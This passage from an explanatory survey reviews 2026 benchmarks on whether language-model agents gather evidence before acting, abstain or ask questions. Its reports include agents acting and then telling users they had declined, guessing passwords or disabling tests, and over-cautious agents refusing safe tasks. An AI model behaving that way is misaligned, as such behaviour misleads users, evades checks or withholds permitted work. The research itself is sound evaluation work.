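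Good calibration inside the safe set is only weak evidence that the model is accurate for the options just outside it, which the agent will certify next. A harder test is to refit the model without data from the outermost options and check whether it predicts them. For the robot, this means leaving out every crossing above 4 km/h and comparing the predicted margins for those crossings with the measured ones.

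Near misses provide evidence before any accident happens. On Mitta and colleagues' grid, a step next to an unsafe cell has about a 1% chance of ending in it, so a builder who counts such steps records about 100 of them for every accident. The map of visited cells showed that the agent with the correct prior repeatedly stood at the edge. For the delivery robot, a near miss is a crossing where the sway came closer to the dangerous level than the model's lower bound allowed. This check doesn't work for dangers that give no warning, such as a plank that breaks without bending first.

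The share of time the agent spends in its default can show that its surroundings have changed. Suppose it asks for help in 2% of familiar cases and 89% of unfamiliar ones, as with the digits and the clothing. If it starts asking in 20% of all cases, about a fifth of them are probably unfamiliar. A share that stays high from the start suggests that the prior or limit is too strict. A low share alone is not reassuring, because an agent that can't recognise unfamiliar cases will also rarely ask.

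The growth of the safe set helps distinguish real danger from excessive caution. If the robot stops at 4 km/h and the measured margin there is nearly zero, it has reached a real limit. If the margin is a comfortable 1 cm but the interval around it is just as wide, the robot has stopped because of the bounds, and it needs more measurements or a better-justified bound. This problem would have been obvious at once in Fiedler and colleagues' runs with B = 20, because most of them never got started.

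A safe set should also be able to shrink, but some algorithms don't allow it. SafeOpt never widens an interval, and LoSBO never removes an option it has certified, because both assume that the function stays the same. If frost weakens the bridge, they will keep treating last month's speeds as safe. A new measurement that falls outside an old interval by more than noise can explain is a sign that the function has changed. The builder should then discard the safe set and start again from behaviour that is known to be safe under the new conditions.

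## Testing whether language-model agents gather evidence before acting

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools, such as functions that look up an order, send a message or delete a file. Reading a record is a way to gather evidence, and issuing a refund is a way to act on it. The agent usually has no explicit threshold for acting and no running total of evidence that a builder could inspect. It must also decide where to look, unlike the networks that learned to wait while watching moving dots. Researchers test whether an agent gathers evidence before acting by studying its log of tool calls, which shows what it read and when it acted.

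### What the agent had established when it acted

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeActBench, a test built around such logs. In one example, a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. Before refunding charge C2, the agent has to establish that C2 is a duplicate, that the rules allow a refund and that the amount is right. If the agent instead reads a different charge, C1, which happens to be for the same amount, the refund is correct only by luck. SafeActBench fails this agent, although a test that checks only the final account balance would pass it.

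SafeActBench keeps an evidence ledger of the facts the agent has established. Each fact is tied to the tool call that produced it and to the charge, person or file it describes. A program then replays the run and checks whether every fact an action required was in the ledger before the agent acted. The program doesn't use a language model as a judge or look at the agent's reasoning.

The 656 cases cover six fields, including customer service, finance and healthcare, and fall into five protocols. Outside the first protocol, a correct run requires about six or seven lookups on average. Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two harnesses (software that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results).

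| Protocol | Cases | What the agent must do | Pass rates of the ten combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static judgement | 86 | Allow, block or defer a proposed action | 78–98% |
| Investigated non-action | 175 | Complete the investigation, then do nothing | 34–73% |
| Single action | 131 | Establish the evidence, then act once | 31–61% |
| Chain of actions | 132 | Also use the results of earlier actions | 12–65% |
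| Branching actions | 132 | Also respect more complex dependencies | 34–66% |

The best combination of model and harness, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, completed 67.2% of all cases, and the worst, GLM-5.2 in ZCode, completed 37.7%. Newer models are now available.

In the single-action cases, agents made between 37% and 67% of their first attempts to act before gathering all the required evidence. Once the evidence was complete, nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time, and the tenth did so 83% of the time. Agents therefore failed more often by acting too early than by choosing the wrong action after investigating. However, the runs in which an agent finished investigating may have been the easier ones, so these figures don't show that forcing agents to finish would raise accuracy in the other runs to 93%. The early-action figures also aren't accident rates. The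 right action was always permitted in these cases, so an early refund was often the right refund, made without sufficient grounds.

These agents are much better at judging an action when given all the evidence than at gathering the evidence and acting on it themselves. On the same 100 single-action cases, three combinations judged a proposed action correctly 95% to 99% of the time when they received all the evidence. When they had to find the evidence and carry out the action themselves, they passed 28% to 52% of the cases.

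Changing the harness can change how an agent fails without making it fail less often. In ZCode, GLM-5.2 failed 66% of single-action runs by acting early and 1% by never acting. In the other harness, it failed 29% by acting early and 37% by never acting. The fall in early actions nearly matched the rise in runs where it never acted, which resembles raising an evidence threshold while keeping the same poor sensor.

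Like other benchmarks for language-model agents, SafeActBench measures behaviour and gives no bound on the error rate in use. An agent that passed all 131 single-action cases could still have a true failure rate as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, and that figure would apply only to new cases drawn in the same way. When Lin and colleagues checked their evaluator, human reviewers disagreed with it on five of 300 actions.

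### When a decisive record is missing

Lin and colleagues then took 43 single-action cases and made one decisive record unavailable in each. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash in their associated harnesses. The agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often than when the record was available, but they still acted in about half of the cases. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent called the tool that normally supplied the record. This doesn't prove that the agent noticed the record was missing before it acted, because the call may have concerned another record or come after the action.

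In 22 of the cases, the researchers also changed a record so that it ruled the action out. The rate of action fell by 55 to 70 percentage points. In the shared harness, DeepSeek still acted in 5 of 20 such cases and GLM in 6 of 22. Unlike the early refunds, these were actions the agent should not have taken at all.

The next table shows how often the agents acted when the record was missing and the researchers changed one other thing.

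| Change | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 23 of 43 |
| The task is marked as urgent | 18 of 43 | 18 of 43 | 23 of 42 |
| A warning states that missing evidence doesn't imply safety | 21 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 21 of 43 |
| The agent receives the relevant tool responses directly | 18 of 43 | 14 of 43 | 13 of 43 |
| The requester claims the record was checked and is satisfactory | 6 of 43 | 10 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

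Urgency and the warning had no clear effect. Receiving the tool responses directly had a clear effect only on Qwen. The requester's claim had the largest effect. Surprisingly, the agents acted much less when the requester assured them that all was well. Lin and colleagues describe this as a response to a claim that conflicts with the evidence. The claim may also have drawn attention to the missing record.

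*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports something similar. When the evidence was neutral, an insistent user raised the abstention rate by 41 points in one model and 21 in another, but a third model barely changed and a fourth almost never abstained. The paper cautions that the user was asking for confirmation, and that replying "I can't confirm this" counts as abstaining. Neither result shows that agents resist pressure in general, and they might well respond differently to a requester whose false claim fits the available records.

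Lin and colleagues also added irrelevant records to the cases with missing evidence. The agents made about one more lookup per run, but there was no clear change in how often they acted.

### Declining early and declining after investigating

A robot stays dry whether it turns back from the bridge immediately or after tapping it and hearing several dull thuds, but it learns about the bridge only if it taps. Lin and colleagues use the term "investigated non-action" for investigating and then not acting. In the 175 cases that test this, no action is justified, and the agent has to complete the investigation before it stops. In 22% to 63% of runs, depending on the combination, the agent did not try to act but stopped before completing the investigation.

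Such a run is a failure because the agent can't tell the customer which condition ruled out the refund, and it might have turned down a valid request in the same way. The run does no harm, however, so a low score on this protocol isn't a sign of danger.

Paired tasks can expose this kind of blanket caution. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs. In each pair, the agent should do what the user wants in one task. The other task differs only by one change to the instruction, the records or the tools, and there the agent should refuse or ask a question. The agent scores only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't expect more than 25%.

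The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but only 59.1% of those that called for holding back. They did best when a necessary tool was missing (67% of pairs) and worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted (28%).

On tasks where the problem came to light only while the agent was working, 74% of failures occurred after the agent had received the decisive information from a tool and carried on. The models were no more likely to hold back correctly on tasks that involved changing something, where the effects could be lasting (58.5%), than on tasks that asked only for information (61.8%). Several models cancelled a flight before finding that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those that called for holding back, the agent acted and then told the user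 that it had declined.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues compare their work with another 2026 benchmark, *Agentic Abstention* by Luo, Wen and Wang, which adapts existing shopping, command-line and question-answering tests. Some tasks become impossible because the request is unclear or rests on a false premise, and others because an item or a prerequisite is missing. *Agentic Abstention* measures whether and how quickly an agent stops, which matters because an agent can do damage before it gives up.

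### Asking for what is missing

An agent can also ask a question instead of acting or refusing, as in the theory of learning from a mentor. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and created three to five gaps in each by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. In one database task, for example, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" without being given a definition of "quick". The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague, who answers only if a question targets one of the gaps.

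With full information, the four models tested solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the programming tasks within three attempts. When some information was missing but they could ask for it, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the programming tasks. This drop overstates how bad they are at asking, because an agent must fill every gap in the information to pass a task. An agent that finds each of four gaps 60% of the time will find all four only 13% of the time, if its misses are independent.

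The benchmark also scores the questions themselves. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve, and precision is the share of its questions that target a gap. The combined score is

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the database tasks, at 57.5%, with 61% recall and 54% precision. GPT-5.3-Codex had similar precision on those tasks but found only 14% of the gaps.

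An agent often has to investigate before it knows what to ask. When Claude Opus 4.6 could ask questions but couldn't look at the database or its documentation, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An agent can also notice a gap in its information without doing anything about it. In 45% of one large class of Claude's failures, it wrote that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

### The pull towards action

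In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone, but the agents made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

The wording of the task made a large difference. When told only to reproduce the bug first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone about as often as before (65.5% compared with 65.0%), and GPT-5.4 mini did so less often (47.5% compared with 60.5%). Also telling the agents they could abstain if there was nothing to fix raised the rates to 80.5% and 88.5%. Setting GPT-5.4 mini to reason for longer barely helped.

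The better instructions also made the agents more likely to leave a bug unfixed when an earlier, faulty fix had failed to remove it. In 150 such cases, Sonnet wrongly left the code alone 81% of the time, up from 71%, and GPT-5.4 mini did so 94% of the time, up from 77%. Success rates didn't clearly change on bugs that nobody had tried to fix, so the instructions did most harm where an agent that checked only superficially could mistake a faulty fix for a good one.

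*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined what coding agents do once they have enough evidence to stop. The researchers gave agents solvable repair tasks and then blocked the tasks, for example by making the source files read-only. In the cases that needed outside help, agents gathered enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and 34% of runs continued until they reached a limit, usually 80 steps. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled tests. Every unsafe request that the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

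Adding a tool for handing the task to a human, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that reached the limit from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share with an unsafe request after sufficient evidence fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Even before this change, the agents could end a run and report that they hadn't verified their work. As with the instructions for bug reports, presenting stopping as an acceptable result helped. A small drawback was that in ten runs, the agent handed over a task it could have completed after another retry.

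### Settling on one reading of a task

An agent may also misinterpret a task at the start and then search only where that interpretation suggests. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of early commitment in a model's internal activations. They had Llama-3.1-70B research each of 100 questions ten times and compared its activations at the fourth step. When the activations were more alike across runs of the same question, the number of steps per run varied less, with a correlation of −0.35. Much of this was because the runs had found the same documents. Once they accounted for the full text each run had read, the correlation was no longer distinguishable from zero.

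Runs that settled on an answer weren't reliably correct either. On 62 questions the model was usually right, and on 21 it was usually wrong but mostly gave the same answer. Its activations were about equally similar in both groups. A builder who trusts an answer because ten runs of an agent agree on it may be making the same mistake as the robot that counted one tap five times. Agreement shows that the agent has settled, but the builder has to check the answer separately to find out whether it settled too soon.

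Mehta and Datta also tried telling the model to commit to a strategy at the third step. The model was right 90.8% of the time with that instruction and 92.3% without it. Their measure can still predict from three partial runs which questions will produce erratic behaviour, so a developer could send those for extra checking.

### Enforcing the pause from outside

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that training, benchmarks and product statistics reward agents for going ahead. They propose "informed abstention", a pause that blocks the next tool call, identifies what is missing and leads to a specific next step. If a required detail is missing, the agent asks for it. If it can't confirm the state of the system, it makes one limited check and then hands the task over if the doubt remains. If nobody has authorised a serious action, it describes the action and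 asks for approval.

In this design, the software around the model enforces these pauses just before each tool call, so the model can't skip the check even if a malicious message leads it to disregard the normal rules.

The researchers tested seven models on 120 hazardous scenarios and 24 safe ones. Without added safeguards, the agents blocked 51% to 80% of the hazardous actions and completed 25% to 92% of the safe tasks. Written instructions to be careful led every model to block more hazardous actions, but some then completed very few safe tasks. GPT-4o's completion rate on safe tasks fell from 79% to 4%. With the external checks, the agents blocked 88% to 91% of the hazardous actions and completed 75% to 92% of the safe tasks.

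This evidence is promising but limited. A score of 22 out of 24 on the safe scenarios is compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 99%. The scenarios were simulated variations on 24 originals, and the hazardous ones contained the same three kinds of gap that the checks are designed to detect. The experiment shows that the checks can catch those gaps, but it doesn't show how many other problems an agent would meet in real work.

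*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) supports a simpler rule, in which the software blocks any attempt to change a record until the agent has logged a successful verification. With the rule, none of 467 changes went through before verification was logged, compared with 4.3% without it, and the agent completed 49.0% of its tasks, compared with 46.2%. Like the shield that Galesloot and colleagues added to learning from recorded data, the rule removes an option instead of discouraging it. But it enforces only the order of the steps, so an agent that verifies the wrong customer and logs a success can still change the record.

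*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) replaces the fixed rule with a graded one. A second model judges whether each state-changing action should run now, and the system blocks the action if the model's probability for "no" reaches a threshold set on calibration data. This is close to an explicit evidence threshold and, like the robot's test, is only as reliable as the model's probabilities.

Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, start from an earlier question, which is whether the agent has any way to improve its evidence. It may need to acquire a missing fact, rearrange facts it already has so that a pattern becomes visible, or probe a system by changing one thing and watching the response. For each available step e, they compare

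expected value of the decision after e − cost of e

with the value of deciding now. The agent should take the step with the highest result, or decide at once if no step is worth its cost. The tiger problem involves the same trade-off, but there the list of steps contained only listening. Their point is that even a perfect calculation can't choose a step that the agent's tools don't offer.

They report no experiments, but other work is relevant to the proposal. Claude's recall fell when it lost access to the database, which supports their claim that an agent needs suitable ways to investigate. In SafeActBench, agents that received the relevant tool responses directly still often acted without the decisive record, which shows that having ways to investigate isn't enough. To separate the two problems, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan suggest comparing an agent that is told which step to take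 with one that only has the step available.

### Training agents to hold back

Training can make the problem worse. *StateAlign* (2026) found that some agents trained by reinforcement learning completed more multi-step tasks than the original model but also had higher rates of what it calls tool hallucination. They often went ahead when they should have asked for information, looked it up or declined. *StateAlign* proposes training on pairs of situations that look alike but call for different actions, much like the pairs in AgentAbstain.

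Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all rose on tasks it hadn't trained on. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned more than a list of typical gaps. The test used only 30 tasks of each kind. The reward also depends on knowing where the gaps are, which trainers know when they create the gaps themselves but rarely know for real tasks.

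Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, avoid the need for a list by trying out the alternatives. They copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and, in each copy, made the agent take a different kind of step: ask, search, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. The agent then finished the task as usual. They scored each result as

success − λ × cost of the interaction − η × critical error,

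where a critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorisation, and λ and η set the penalties. A small controller learned to predict these scores and chose the kind of step for the agent. It raised the overall score on ToolSandbox, a test of multi-step tool use, by up to 0.0575. That score covers performance on the whole task, so the gain doesn't show by itself that irreversible errors became rarer.

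The paper also proves that if the controller's estimate of how much better the best step is than any other is never off by more than ε, the step it chooses is at most ε worse than the best one. Liu, Jiao and colleagues don't establish such an ε for the trained controller, and their data would make it hard to do so for rare harm, because they tried each step only once at each decision point. A critical error followed about 4% of the time, and a single trial of a step with that level of risk will miss the danger 96% of the time.
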